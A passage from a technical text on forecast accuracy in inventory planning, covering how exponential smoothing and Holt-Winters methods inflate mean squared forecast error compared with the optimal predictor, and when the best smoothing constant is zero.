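Additive Holt-Winters without a trend combines the two ideas by forecasting demand as a level plus the index for the coming month. In the error-correction form that SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* gives, the forecaster adds α × error to the level and d × error to the index for the month just ended, where d = δ(1 − α). The weights on past demand look like those of SES with a spike one year back. With monthly data, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, demand in the same month last year has a weight of 0.097, compared with 0.017 under SES.

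The inflation has a short derivation, again for i.i.d. demand measured in units of σ from its mean. Consider the quantity

level²/α + (sum of the squared indices)/d

When the forecaster raises the level by αe and one index by de, this quantity changes by 2e × (level + index) + (α + d)e². Level plus index is the forecast F, so the average change is −2V + (α + d)(1 + V). In the long run the average change must be zero, and therefore

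inflation = 1 + V = 2/(2 − α − d)

The length of the season doesn't affect the inflation. McKenzie's separate variances for the level and the index, plus twice the covariance between them, add up to the same result. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the inflation is 1.163, compared with 1.111 for SES, and with δ = 0.3 it is 1.28. In the long run, then, a needless seasonal term inflates forecast error about as much as a needless trend term. These figures leave out the years when poor starting values for the indices still affect the forecasts.

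For the full method, with level, trend and season, McKenzie offers an algorithm but no closed formula. A numerical calculation for monthly data with α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 gives an inflation of about 1.23. The deductions for level, trend and season nearly add up:

1 / inflation ≈ 1 − α/2 − b/(2α + b) − d/2

This approximation also gives 1.23. It is not safe for large constants, because the full method can become unstable. McKenzie found that some smoothing constants between 0 and 1 give an infinite error variance, which happens when old observations don't lose their influence on the forecast. He reports Sweet's numerical finding that the usual range of 0 to 1 is safe for seasons of up to four periods but not for longer ones, so the problem affects monthly and weekly data. McKenzie's remedy is to lower one or more of the constants. He adds that if a fitting program chooses unstable constants,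 there is a real possibility that the model itself is wrong for at least part of the data.

A real season is still worth modelling. Udenio, Vatamidou and Fransoo (2023), in *Exponential smoothing forecasts*, compared additive seasonal smoothing without a trend against SES. When demand was seasonal, the seasonal method's forecast errors were up to 40% lower with the best smoothing constants. The benefit was not obvious when the season was weak or the constants were high.

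With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the seasonal method's MSFE is 0.052σ² higher than that of SES when demand has no seasonality. SES cannot follow a stable monthly pattern, so such a pattern raises its MSFE by 1.05 to 1.23 times the pattern's variance, depending on its shape. The two methods therefore break even when the pattern's standard deviation is roughly a fifth of σ. If σ = 10, this could be a smooth yearly wave that peaks 3 units above the mean and falls to 3 units below it, which a planner would hardly notice on a graph.

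A missing component can also distort the others. Winters warns that if sales grow steadily and the method has no trend term, the seasonal indices absorb part of the growth, and the twelve monthly ratios start to add up to more than the 12 they should.

### SES when demand is autocorrelated

With autocorrelated demand, next period's demand is no longer independent of the forecast. The MSFE then has three parts:

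MSFE = variance of demand + variance of forecast − 2 × covariance of forecast and next demand

Write ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on for the autocorrelations at lags 1, 2, 3 and beyond, and σ² for the variance of demand. The latest demand has weight α in the forecast and correlation ρ₁ with next demand, the one before has weight α(1 − α) and correlation ρ₂, and so on. The covariance is therefore σ²αR, where

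R = ρ₁ + (1 − α)ρ₂ + (1 − α)²ρ₃ + …

The variance of the forecast comes from quality control, where engineers plot the same smoothed average on control charts. Vermaat, van der Meulen and Does (2008), in *Asymptotic behavior of the variance of the EWMA statistic for autoregressive processes*, state it for any stationary series. In the notation used here it is

variance of forecast = σ² × α/(2 − α) × (1 + 2(1 − α)R)

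Positive autocorrelation makes the forecast more variable, because high figures come in runs and don't cancel each other out. It also raises the covariance, and that effect is stronger. Putting the parts together gives

**MSFE of SES = σ² × 2/(2 − α) × (1 − αR)**

When demand is i.i.d., R is zero and the result reduces to the earlier formula. Setting α = 1 gives 2σ²(1 − ρ₁), the MSFE of the naive forecast.

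If an item's autocorrelations are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at the first three lags and zero after that, then with α = 0.2, R = 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.524. The MSFE is 1.111 × 0.895 = 0.995σ², so SES does about as well as a constant forecast at the true mean. If the autocorrelations are instead −0.3 and 0.1 at the first two lags and zero after that, R is −0.22 and the MSFE is 1.16σ², higher than for i.i.d. demand.

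These figures don't measure the inflation, because they compare the MSFE with the variance of demand. When demand is autocorrelated, the optimal MSFE is smaller than σ², so an SES forecast that is as accurate as the constant mean may still be much less accurate than the best available forecast. For AR(1) demand, R has a simple closed form, and the statistician Cox compared the SES error with that of the best linear predictor.

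### Weights and inflation for each rule

The examples in the table use M = 9, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, with monthly seasons, b = αβ and d = δ(1 − α). All the inflation figures are long-run values for i.i.d. demand.

| Rule | Weights on past demand | Inflation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast at the true mean | none | 1 | 1 |
| Moving average | 1/M on each of the last M figures | 1 + 1/M | 1.111 |
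| Naive forecast | 1 on the latest figure | 2 | 2 |
| SES | α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)², … | 2/(2 − α) | 1.111 |
| Holt's method | α + b on the latest figure, then falling and eventually negative | 1 + (2α² + αb + 2b)/(α(4 − 2α − b)) | 1.173 |
| SES on the same month only | δ, δ(1 − δ), … on figures 1, 2, … years old | 2/(2 − δ) | 1.053 |
| Additive Holt-Winters, no trend | as SES for the latest 11 months, with a spike one year back | 2/(2 − α − d) | 1.163 |
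| Additive Holt-Winters with trend | as Holt's method at first, with a spike one year back | no closed formula | about 1.23 |

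## Why a linear forecasting rule cannot beat the optimal predictor

Every rule in the table above except the constant forecast has an inflation of more than 1 when demand is i.i.d. For other kinds of stationary demand the figures change, but they still can't fall below 1, because a rule's MSFE equals the optimal MSFE plus the mean squared gap between its forecast and the optimal one. Another proof, which divides demand into cycles of different lengths, needs a little more mathematics but also shows which movements in demand cause a rule's extra error.

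### Demand as a mix of cycles

Any stationary demand series behaves like a mix of waves of different lengths, with random heights and timing. A wave that repeats every P periods has frequency ω = 2π/P. The shortest wave that weekly data can show lasts two weeks, one high week and one low week, and has frequency π. Waves that take years to complete have frequencies close to 0.

The *spectrum* of demand gives the contribution of each frequency to the variance. On a suitable scale, its average over all frequencies from 0 to π equals the variance of demand. I.i.d. demand has a flat spectrum, since no cycle length matters more than any other. For AR(1) demand with shock variance v,

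spectrum = v / (1 + φ² − 2φ cos ω)

The cough medicine had φ = 0.6 and v = 64. The spectrum of its weekly demand falls from 400 for the slowest waves to 25 for the two-week wave and averages 100, the variance of that demand. Most of the variance comes from slow waves, because an outbreak takes several weeks to fade.

A linear filter can change a wave's height and timing but not its length. For example, the errors of the naive forecast come from a linear filter that takes the change in demand from one week to the next. If demand alternates between 5 above and 5 below its mean, the errors alternate between +10 and −10, so the filter doubles the wave's height and multiplies its variance by 4. A smooth wave that repeats every 52 weeks hardly changes from one week to the next, so its variance in the errors is only 1.5% of its variance in demand.

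### The error filter

Every linear rule has an *error filter*, which turns demand into the rule's one-step errors. If the rule puts weights c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on on past demand, then

error = demand − c₀ × last demand − c₁ × the demand before that − …

It helps to write z for a delay of one period (in this section, z is not the service factor). The rule's weights then form the series W(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + …, and the error filter is

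H(z) = 1 − zW(z)

The first coefficient of H is 1 for every rule because a firm forecasts before it knows the demand, so the whole new demand figure goes into the error.

With β = 1 − α (not the trend constant of Holt's method here), the coefficients for SES are 1, −α, −αβ, −αβ² and so on. They add up to

H(z) = (1 − z) / (1 − βz)

Each SES error is the latest change in demand plus β times the previous error. The shop's six weeks of data fit this formula. In week 2, for example, demand fell by 15 after an error of +6 in week 1, so the error was −15 + 0.8 × 6 = −10.2, matching the table.

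Putting the complex number e^(−iω) in place of z gives the effect of the filter on a wave of frequency ω. The squared size of the result, |H|², is the factor by which the filter multiplies the variance of that wave. Adding up the waves gives, for a rule with the right mean,

MSFE = average over all frequencies of |H|² × demand spectrum

### The proof

The optimal predictor's errors are the shocks, and demand is a weighted sum of these shocks with weights 1, w₁, w₂ and so on. Its spectrum is therefore v times the squared size of the series 1 + w₁z + w₂z² + …. To get from shocks to a rule's errors, multiply this series by the error filter:

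G(z) = H(z) × (1 + w₁z + w₂z² + …) = 1 + g₁z + g₂z² + …

Both factors start with 1, so G does too. The MSFE is v times the average of |G|² over frequency. According to *Parseval's theorem*, this average equals the sum of the squared coefficients. Expanding |G|² gives those squares plus terms in cos ω, cos 2ω and so on, and each cosine averages zero over the range from 0 to π. Therefore

**MSFE = v × (1 + g₁² + g₂² + …) ≥ v**

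The optimal MSFE is v, so the inflation is 1 + g₁² + g₂² + …, which is never less than 1.

For the cough medicine and SES with α = 0.2, G has the coefficients 1, 0.4, 0.08, −0.08, −0.15 and so on. Their squares add up to 1.34, so the MSFE is 64 × 1.34, or about 85, and the shop needs 16% more safety stock than with optimal forecasts. After the 1, the coefficient 0.4 has the largest effect. It is that large because 60% of each shock carries over to the next week's demand, but SES adds only 20% of the shock to the forecast.

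Caldentey and Xie use this argument for a platform that divides orders between N sellers. Their inequality has a factor of 1/N where their definitions give 1/N². This slip doesn't affect whether the inequality holds, because the factor appears on both sides.

### Which cycles SES weakens and which it strengthens

For SES, the factor at each frequency is

|H|² = 2(1 − cos ω) / (1 + β² − 2β cos ω)

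The table gives its value for six cycle lengths.

| Cycle length | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 26 weeks | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 14 weeks | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 8 weeks | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| 4 weeks | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.60 |
| 2 weeks | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| Average over all frequencies | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.33 |

With α = 0.2, SES removes 72% of the variance of a yearly wave from the errors. Cycles of about 14 weeks have the same variance in the errors as in demand. Shorter cycles have more, because by the time the forecast has risen, demand is already falling. The variance of a two-week wave rises by 23%. The break-even length is where cos ω = 1 − α/2, which is about 20 weeks for α = 0.1 and 9 weeks for α = 0.5. A higher α removes more of the slow movement in demand and amplifies more of the fast movement.

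For i.i.d. demand the spectrum is flat, so the inflation is the average of |H|², which is 2/(2 − α), as before. For other demand, the inflation depends on the shape of the spectrum. Suppose a second item has φ = −0.6, so that a high week tends to precede a low one. If it and the cough medicine both have a variance of 100, both have an optimal MSFE of 64. But the second item's spectrum rises from 25 for the slowest waves to 400 for the two-week wave, the reverse of the cough medicine's. SES with α = 0.2 has an MSFE of 85 for the cough medicine and 120 for the second item. Caldentey and Xie make the related point that if the sellers on their platform forecast with simple rules, the platform has to consider whether the demand it sends them bounces from day to day or drifts in slow waves.

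### Why no rule can weaken every cycle

It would be convenient to have a filter that weakened all cycles at once. For SES, though, the average of log |H|² over frequency is exactly zero. The logarithm of the denominator is

log |1 − βz|² = −2 × (β cos ω + β² cos 2ω / 2 + β³ cos 3ω / 3 + …)

and every cosine averages zero. The numerator is the limiting case β = 1, and its logarithm also averages zero. Since the logs balance, any reduction at some frequencies comes with an increase at others. With α = 0.2, cycles longer than 14 weeks occupy only 14% of the frequency range. SES weakens these a great deal and strengthens the other 86% a little.

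The average log is also zero for moving averages, and for any rule whose weights are positive and add up to 1. For other rules it can be above zero, but it can't be below zero because the first coefficient of H is 1.

The geometric mean of a set of numbers is the exponential of their average log, and it is never larger than the ordinary mean. For SES, the geometric mean of |H|² × spectrum is the geometric mean of the spectrum alone, since |H|² contributes nothing. The MSFE is the ordinary mean of the same quantity, so

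MSFE ≥ geometric mean of the demand spectrum

The geometric mean on the right is the smallest MSFE that any linear forecast can reach. This is the *Kolmogorov-Szegő formula*, which Georgiou, in *Distances between power spectral densities*, states as

optimal MSFE = exp(average over frequency of log spectrum)

The arithmetic mean of the cough medicine's demand spectrum is 100, which equals the variance of demand. The geometric mean is 64, which equals the optimal mean squared forecast error (MSFE). When a spectrum is flat, the two means are equal and past demand doesn't help forecast future demand.

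*Prediction Theory for Stationary Functional Time Series* (2020) describes this minimum as the size of the new randomness that enters the series at each step. The minimum would be zero if demand had no waves in some band of frequencies, because the average log would then be minus infinity and an unlimited history would allow perfect forecasts. But real demand nearly always contains some noise. *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that if a series contains independent noise with variance s, its least error variance is at least s.

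The formula also assumes an unlimited history, and the smallest possible error is larger with less history. The snack shop's optimal MSFE is 100 with unlimited history, but the best linear forecast has an MSFE of 105 with one week of sales, 101.2 with two weeks and 100.3 with three.

### When SES is the optimal predictor

The ordinary and geometric means are equal only if |H|² × spectrum is the same at every frequency, that is, only if the rule's errors are uncorrelated. At frequency 0, |H|² is zero for any rule whose weights add up to 1, because such a rule eventually adjusts fully to a permanent change in level. The means can then be equal only if the demand spectrum is infinite at that frequency. SES with a positive α, moving averages and Holt's method therefore always have an inflation above 1 when the demand spectrum is finite at frequency 0, as it is for AR(1) and MA(1) demand.

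What kind of demand has an infinite spectrum at frequency 0? The economist John Muth (1960), in *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts*, answered this for SES. Milton Friedman had assumed that consumers forecast their income by exponential smoothing and, according to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, an online lecture, justified this only informally. Muth looked for a series that would make Friedman's rule optimal. It consists of a level that wanders, plus noise that lasts one period:

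level = last level + level shock

demand = level + noise

Let q be the variance of the level shocks and r the variance of the noise. Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, gives a short derivation. The change in demand from one period to the next is

change = level shock + noise − last noise

Its variance is q + 2r, neighbouring changes have a covariance of −r, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. An MA(1) series has the same pattern, so the change also equals

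change = shock − θ × last shock

where v(1 + θ²) = q + 2r and vθ = r, and θ lies between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this the ARIMA(0,1,1) model. The next shock is unknown, so the optimal forecast is the latest demand minus θ times the latest shock. But the latest demand is the old forecast plus the latest shock, and therefore

optimal forecast = old forecast + (1 − θ) × latest shock

This is SES with α = 1 − θ.

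Dividing one variance equation by the other gives α²/(1 − α) = q/r, so the optimal α depends only on how fast the level moves relative to the noise. In QuantEcon's example, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and the level shocks have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the optimal α 0.18. The MSFE is then 30.5, of which 25 comes from noise and 5.5 from uncertainty about the level.

Mincer (1969), in *Models of Adaptive Forecasting*, states the same condition in terms of shocks. Exponential smoothing is optimal if and only if the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on all equal α. If α = 0.2, a shock of 10 units raises expected demand by 2 units in every later period. This is why, as Muth showed, the best forecast for next period is also the best forecast for any later period.

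Muth's model suits a firm that orders stock every period. *Periodic review stochastic inventory problem with forecast updates* (1998) examined an inventory problem in which mean demand changes as in Muth's model and the firm cannot observe it directly. It found that, for reasonable values of the two variances, a firm that minimises only its immediate expected cost does almost as well as one that plans ahead.

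Other smoothing methods are also optimal for certain models of demand. Many forecasters once dismissed exponential smoothing either as a special case of ARIMA models or as a rule of thumb without a statistical basis. Gardner reports that research since 1985 has reversed this view, and that smoothing methods are optimal for a broader class of models than ARIMA.

### The cost of a wrong smoothing constant

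Suppose that the level does wander but the firm uses the wrong α. In terms of shocks, the model has the filter (1 − θz)/(1 − z). Multiplying it by the SES error filter cancels the factor 1 − z:

G(z) = (1 − θz) / (1 − βz)

The coefficients are 1, β − θ, (β − θ)β, (β − θ)β² and so on. Adding up their squares gives

**inflation = 1 + (β − θ)² / (1 − β²)**

If θ = 0.8, the right smoothing constant is α = 0.2. A firm that uses α = 0.1 has β = 0.9, which multiplies its forecast error variance by 1 + 0.01/0.19 = 1.053. With α = 0.4, β is 0.6 and the factor is 1 + 0.04/0.64 = 1.063. The firm needs about 3% more safety stock in either case, so a moderate error in α adds little safety stock.

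Setting α too low inflates forecast error more than setting it too high by the same amount. Halving the optimal α inflates the error nearly as much as doubling it, although the change in α is half as large. The inflation factor is only 1.02 at α = 0.3 but 1.23 at α = 0.05, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero because the forecast falls further behind the level. For the naive forecast (α = 1), it is 1.64.

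When θ = 1 the level is constant, and the formula reduces to 2/(2 − α), the inflation for i.i.d. demand. A low α is then not a problem if the forecast starts at the right level. Whether a low α is safe therefore depends on whether the level moves, which a short sales history may not reveal.

### What the inequality depends on

The proof doesn't require a rule's weights to add up to 1. It uses only the first coefficient of H, which is 1 whatever the weights are. Caldentey and Xie assume a sum of 1 so that the forecast has the right mean, but as Mincer notes, this is necessary only if the forecast has no constant term. For example, the optimal forecast for the cough medicine is 40 + 0.6 × latest demand, so its only weight is 0.6. Without the 40, the forecast would be too low by 40 on average, which would add 1,600 to the MSFE.

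The average of |H|² × spectrum is meaningful only if it is finite. When demand is nonstationary because its level wanders, the spectrum is infinite at frequency 0, but |H|² is zero there, and the factor that cancelled above keeps the product finite. The inequality therefore also holds for Muth's model, although Caldentey and Xie exclude ARIMA demand from theirs.

A change in the pattern of demand is a more serious problem in practice, because a predictor that was optimal for the old pattern may be poor for the new one. If the cough medicine's demand becomes i.i.d. and the shop keeps using φ = 0.6, the inflation is 1 + 0.6² = 1.36, compared with 1.11 for SES with α = 0.2. Georgiou gives the general formula for a predictor that is optimal for the wrong spectrum. The inflation is the arithmetic mean, across frequencies, of the ratio of the true spectrum to the assumed one, divided by the geometric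 mean of that ratio.

**Invertibility.** The proof works with any uncorrelated shocks that generate demand, but no forecaster can reach the bound it gives if the shocks can't be recovered from past sales. The snack shop's sales were 75 + e + 2 × the previous e, where e had a variance of 25. SES with α = 0.2 has an MSFE of 127.8 for this item. In terms of e, the squared coefficients of G add up to 5.11, and 5.11 × 25 = 127.8. In terms of the shocks that the shop can recover from its sales, which have a variance of 100, they add up to 1.278, and the MSFE is again 127.8. Both 25 and 100 are valid lower bounds, but only 100 is the optimal MSFE, so SES inflates the MSFE by a factor of 1.278, not 5.11.

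The optimal predictor uses only the item's own demand history, so a firm with better information can beat it. In QuantEcon's example, the minimum MSFE from demand history alone is 30.5. A firm that could see the level itself would have an MSFE of 26, which comes from the noise and the next level shock.

With Gaussian demand, even a non-linear rule such as the ratio version of Holt-Winters can't beat the optimal predictor. For other demand, *Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (2020) derives a lower bound on the root MSFE of every forecasting algorithm. The bound is the Kolmogorov-Szegő value multiplied by a factor that is 1 for Gaussian demand and smaller for demand that is further from Gaussian. A non-linear rule could therefore in principle achieve an error below the Kolmogorov-Szegő value when demand isn't Gaussian, but the bound doesn't show how.

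The optimal predictor assumes known parameters. Estimating its k parameters from n periods of demand adds roughly k/n to the inflation. For an AR(1) model with an unknown mean and φ, 24 months of data give an inflation of about 1.08. SES with α = 0.1 has an inflation of 1.05 when φ = 0.1 and 1.43 when φ = 0.6. So the fitted model would probably be less accurate than SES for an item with weak autocorrelation and much more accurate for one like the cough medicine. Gardner concluded in 2005 that it was still difficult to beat a single method, smoothing with a trend that fades over time, applied to every series.

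**A horizon of one period.** Two weeks ahead, a forecaster doesn't know either of the next two shocks. Mincer gives the smallest MSFE for a forecast k periods ahead as

v × (1 + w₁² + … + wₖ₋₁²)

The first k coefficients of G are then the same for every rule, and the rest of the proof doesn't change. For the cough medicine two weeks ahead, the minimum MSFE is 64 × 1.36 = 87. SES with α = 0.2 has an MSFE of 104, so its inflation is 1.19, compared with 1.34 one week ahead. These figures are for demand in a single week. A firm that has to cover total demand over several weeks also needs to know how the errors in those weeks are related.

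A firm may have reasons to accept a larger MSFE. Wildi (2026), in *Sign Accuracy, Mean-Squared Error and the Rate of Zero Crossings*, uses MA(1) demand with a = 0.5 as an example. The optimal forecast is the mean plus half the latest shock, and because the shocks are uncorrelated, this forecast is less smooth than demand itself. Wildi's method finds the most accurate linear predictor for a chosen degree of smoothness, measured by the average time between sign changes. A planner who dislikes frequent changes of plan might prefer such a forecast, but its larger MSFE still requires more safety stock.

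## When the best smoothing constant is zero

SES is the optimal predictor when the level of demand wanders in a particular way. When demand is stationary, SES with any positive α has a larger MSFE than the optimal predictor, and the α with the smallest MSFE may be zero. In that case, a firm would forecast more accurately by using the same figure every period than by smoothing.

### A forecast that stops moving

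An error of 10 units moves the SES forecast by 2 units if α = 0.2, by 0.1 units if α = 0.01, and not at all if α = 0. *Constant Model with First-Order Exponential Smoothing*, a help page for SAP's business software, warns that the forecast does not react to current data when α = 0. The page gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the most common range for α, so many users may never try a value near zero.

A firm that sets α to exactly 0 keeps its initial forecast forever, so its MSFE is σ² plus the squared distance between that forecast and the true mean μ. With a tiny α and a very long history, the weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on are almost equal over hundreds of periods, so the forecast is close to a plain average of past demand and its MSFE approaches σ². Below, "α = 0 is best" means that no positive α has an MSFE below σ², the MSFE of a constant forecast at μ.

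### The condition for a positive α

The general formula for the MSFE of SES contains R, the sum of the autocorrelations with weights that shrink by a factor of 1 − α at each lag. It rearranges to

**MSFE / variance of demand = 1 + (1 − 2R) × α/(2 − α)**

Since α/(2 − α) is positive for every positive α, SES beats the constant forecast only if R is greater than ½. A forecast that moves adds its own variance to the error, but it also removes some error if it tends to move in the same direction as next period's demand. When R is below ½, it adds more error than it removes.

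For i.i.d. demand, R is zero whatever the value of α, so α = 0 is always best.

When α is very small, R is the sum of all the autocorrelations, so a little smoothing helps if that sum is greater than ½. Equivalently, it helps if the demand spectrum at frequency 0 is more than twice the variance of demand. The cough medicine easily meets this condition, with a spectrum of 400 at frequency 0 and a variance of 100. An item with autocorrelations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at the first three lags barely meets it, because they add up to 0.6. Its best α is about 0.14, which reduces the MSFE by only 0.7% compared with a constant forecast.

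### MA(1) demand

MA(1) demand has only one non-zero autocorrelation, ρ, at lag 1, so R = ρ and

MSFE / variance = 1 + (1 − 2ρ) × α/(2 − α)

For MA(1) demand, the correlation ρ is a/(1 + a²), which can't exceed ½, so no positive α can beat the constant forecast. A positive α can tie with it only when a = 1, which makes ρ exactly ½. Every α from 0 to 1 then gives an MSFE of σ², twice the optimal predictor's.

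SES can fail to benefit from a clear pattern. The snack shop's sales in neighboring weeks have a correlation of 0.4, yet SES with α = 0.2 has an MSFE of 127.8, compared with 125 for a constant forecast and 100 for the optimal one. Only the latest sales figure is correlated with next week's sales, but if SES puts a weight of 0.2 on this week, it also puts 0.16 on last week, 0.128 on the week before and so on, and these older figures add noise.

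When ρ is negative, SES does worse than a constant forecast. For the washing powder, with a = −0.4, the inflation is 1.16 for a constant forecast and 1.38 for SES with α = 0.2. Households that stockpile one week buy less the next, just after the forecast has gone up.

### AR(1) demand and the threshold of one third

The autocorrelations of AR(1) demand are φ, φ², φ³ and so on, so R is a geometric series that adds up to φ/(1 − (1 − α)φ). Substituting this into the formula gives

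MSFE / variance = 2(1 − φ) / ((2 − α)(1 − φ + αφ))

Hsieh and colleagues derive the MSFE of SES for AR(1) demand over any lead time, and their formula gives the same result when the firm has to cover only one period.

The numerator doesn't depend on α, so the best α is the one that makes the denominator largest. The slope of the denominator is

3φ − 1 − 2φα

If φ is ⅓ or less, including all negative values, this slope is negative for every positive α, and α = 0 is best. If φ is greater than ⅓, the slope is zero at

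**best α = (3φ − 1) / (2φ)**

With this α, the MSFE is 8φ(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)² times the variance of demand. Dividing by the optimal predictor's share of the variance, 1 − φ², gives

inflation of the best SES = 8φ / (1 + φ)³

For φ above ⅓, the inflation in forecast error variance is largest at φ = ½, where it is 32/27, or about 1.19. A firm that uses the best α therefore needs at most 9% more safety stock than one that uses the optimal predictor. When α = 0 is best, the inflation is 1/(1 − φ²). This is at most 1.125 for φ between 0 and ⅓, but it grows without limit as φ approaches −1.

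| φ | Best α | Inflation at α = 0 | Inflation at α = 0.2 | Inflation at best α | Extra safety stock at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 2.78 | 67% |
| −0.4 | 0 | 1.19 | 1.40 | 1.19 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 2% |
| ⅓ | 0 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.19 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 8% |
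| 0.8 | 0.88 | 2.78 | 1.71 | 1.10 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 10.26 | 2.37 | 1.02 | 1% |

The best smoothing constant is zero even for an item with a correlation of 0.3 between neighboring periods. The optimal forecast for that item is 0.7 × μ + 0.3 × latest demand, but SES has no separate term for the mean and has to estimate it from past demand. Raising α makes the forecast respond more to the latest demand but makes its estimate of the mean noisier. When the correlation φ is below ⅓, the noisier estimate always adds more error than the quicker response removes.

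Above the threshold, α doesn't need to be very precise. The cough medicine has φ = 0.6, and its best α of 0.67 gives an MSFE of 75. Any α between 0.4 and 1 gives an MSFE of 80 or less. The usual low values do worse, with α = 0.2 giving 85, but that is still better than the constant forecast's 100. In general, SES beats the constant forecast for any α less than twice the best one, which includes every α between 0 and 1 if φ is above ½.

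*A Note on Exponential Smoothing and Autocorrelated Inputs* (1963) calculated the range of smoothing constants that minimizes the error for demand with this kind of autocorrelation, which it describes as common in sales data. Gardner calls SES the most robust forecasting method and lists AR(1) series among those on which it has performed well, even though it is not optimal for them. The table supports Gardner's view for positive φ, provided that the firm chooses α to suit the item, but not for strongly negative φ, where even the best SES forecast is a constant and the optimal predictor is far more accurate.

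According to Gardner, Johnston and Boylan argue that α should not exceed 0.5, because above that value the forecast is safe for only one period ahead. He objects that they don't reconcile this with the many series for which a higher α is optimal. For a firm that restocks every period, only the one-period-ahead forecast matters, and the best α for AR(1) demand is above 0.5 whenever φ is above 0.5.

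### What a fitted α of zero means

When a planner's software tries every α on an item's history and finds that zero works best, the item's demand may still be predictable. An AR(1) item with φ = −0.8 has a best α of zero, yet 64% of its variance is predictable from last period's demand. The best α is also zero for i.i.d. demand, which is unpredictable.

The planner can tell which of these cases applies from the forecast errors. If the forecast is always the mean, each error is the deviation of demand from its mean, so the errors have the same autocorrelations as demand. If they alternate between positive and negative, the planner can forecast the next period as the mean plus φ times the latest deviation, which is the optimal predictor for AR(1) demand.

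Gardner reports a more elaborate version of the same correction. James Taylor forecast half-hourly electricity demand with a seasonal smoothing method, found that neighboring errors were correlated, and added an AR(1) term for them. He estimated its coefficient together with the smoothing constants. The corrected forecasts were more accurate than the standard seasonal method's.

A program can also arrive at zero by mistake. Suppose that demand moves in waves of about eight weeks, according to

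deviation = last deviation − 0.5 × the deviation before that + shock

The first four autocorrelations are 0.67, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.25, but the sum over all lags is only ⅓, so a small α makes the forecast worse than α = 0. With α = 0.1, the MSFE is 0.7% above the variance of demand. But R rises above ½ once α exceeds about 0.18, and the naive forecast, α = 1, has an MSFE of two thirds of the variance. A search that started at zero and stopped when the error began to rise would miss this. Gardner considers a simple grid search good enough for SES, but for this item the grid has to extend to 1.

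### A small α on a level that moves

The advice to use a low α depends on a constant mean. Suppose instead that the level of demand wanders as in Muth's model, with level shocks of variance q and noise of variance r. The MSFE of SES then has two parts:

MSFE = 2r/(2 − α) + q/(α(2 − α))

As α goes to 0, the part that comes from noise falls towards r, while the part that comes from the forecast's lag behind the level grows without limit.

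In QuantEcon's example, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and the level shocks have a standard deviation of 1. The best α, 0.18, gives an MSFE of 30.5. With α = 0.01 the MSFE is 75.4, of which 50.3 comes from the lag. A firm that knew the true level today and kept its forecast fixed would have an error variance of 26 next week, but 77 after a year. Weekly changes in the level are small compared with the noise, so a planner looking at a few months of sales might well conclude that the mean was constant.

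In this example, choosing α too small can raise the MSFE far more than choosing it too large. If the level is constant, α = 0.1 raises the MSFE by 5% and α = 0.01 raises it by 0.5%. If the level wanders, α = 0.1 raises it by 3% and α = 0.01 raises it by 147%. A firm that can't tell which is true should not choose 0.01 to reduce the MSFE by a few percent, because its safety stock could end up 57% too large.

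### A small α on a short history

Even when the mean is constant, a small α can give poor forecasts if the firm has only a short demand history, because the initial forecast keeps so much weight. With α = 0.01, that weight is still 59% after a year of weekly data.

The table gives the inflation for i.i.d. demand when the firm uses its first demand figure as the initial forecast and then smooths for N more periods. The SES values come from the short-history formula of Prak and colleagues. The last row is for a plain average of all N + 1 demand figures.

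| Rule | N = 12 | N = 52 | N = 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SES, α = 0.01 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| SES, α = 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| SES, α = 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| SES, α = 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Plain average | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

After 52 weeks, α = 0.01 inflates forecast error much more than α = 0.2 does, although its long-run inflation factor is close to 1. It does better than α = 0.2 only after more than two years of weekly data. With this starting value, the best α is about 0.15 after 12 periods and 0.05 after 52, and it reaches zero only with an unlimited history.

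A better starting value solves most of the problem. If the firm starts from the average of 12 weeks instead of one, and then smooths for a year with α = 0.01, the inflation is 1.03 instead of 1.35. The firm could also set α to 1/n when it has n demand figures, so that the forecast is always the plain average of the whole history.

Gardner describes a method by Ralph Snyder that combines this idea with ordinary smoothing. The smoothing constant changes each period and approaches a long-run value that the user picks. The method needs no initial forecast. On 111 series from a forecasting competition, the method was about as accurate as SES for monthly data and slightly more accurate for annual and quarterly data.

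That is a modest gain, and a larger study found even less. Gardner reports that Makridakis and Hibon (1991) tried many starting values on 1,001 series, including the first observation and zero, and found little difference in forecast accuracy. This probably doesn't contradict the table, because they fitted the smoothing constants to each series. After a bad start, a small α gives large errors for a long time, so fitting tends to produce a larger one. Makridakis and Hibon also warned that their conclusion might not hold for individual series. The starting value is likely to matter most when somebody sets a low α by hand and applies it to new items.

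Stephen Satchell and Allan Timmermann worked out the optimal weights for a series with a finite history, whereas Muth's proof assumes that the level has been wandering forever. According to Gardner's summary, exponentially declining weights are surprisingly robust unless the level shocks are exceptionally small compared with the noise. In that case the level is nearly constant, the best α is close to zero, and a firm with a short history should weight all its data almost equally.

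### Ten sellers on one platform

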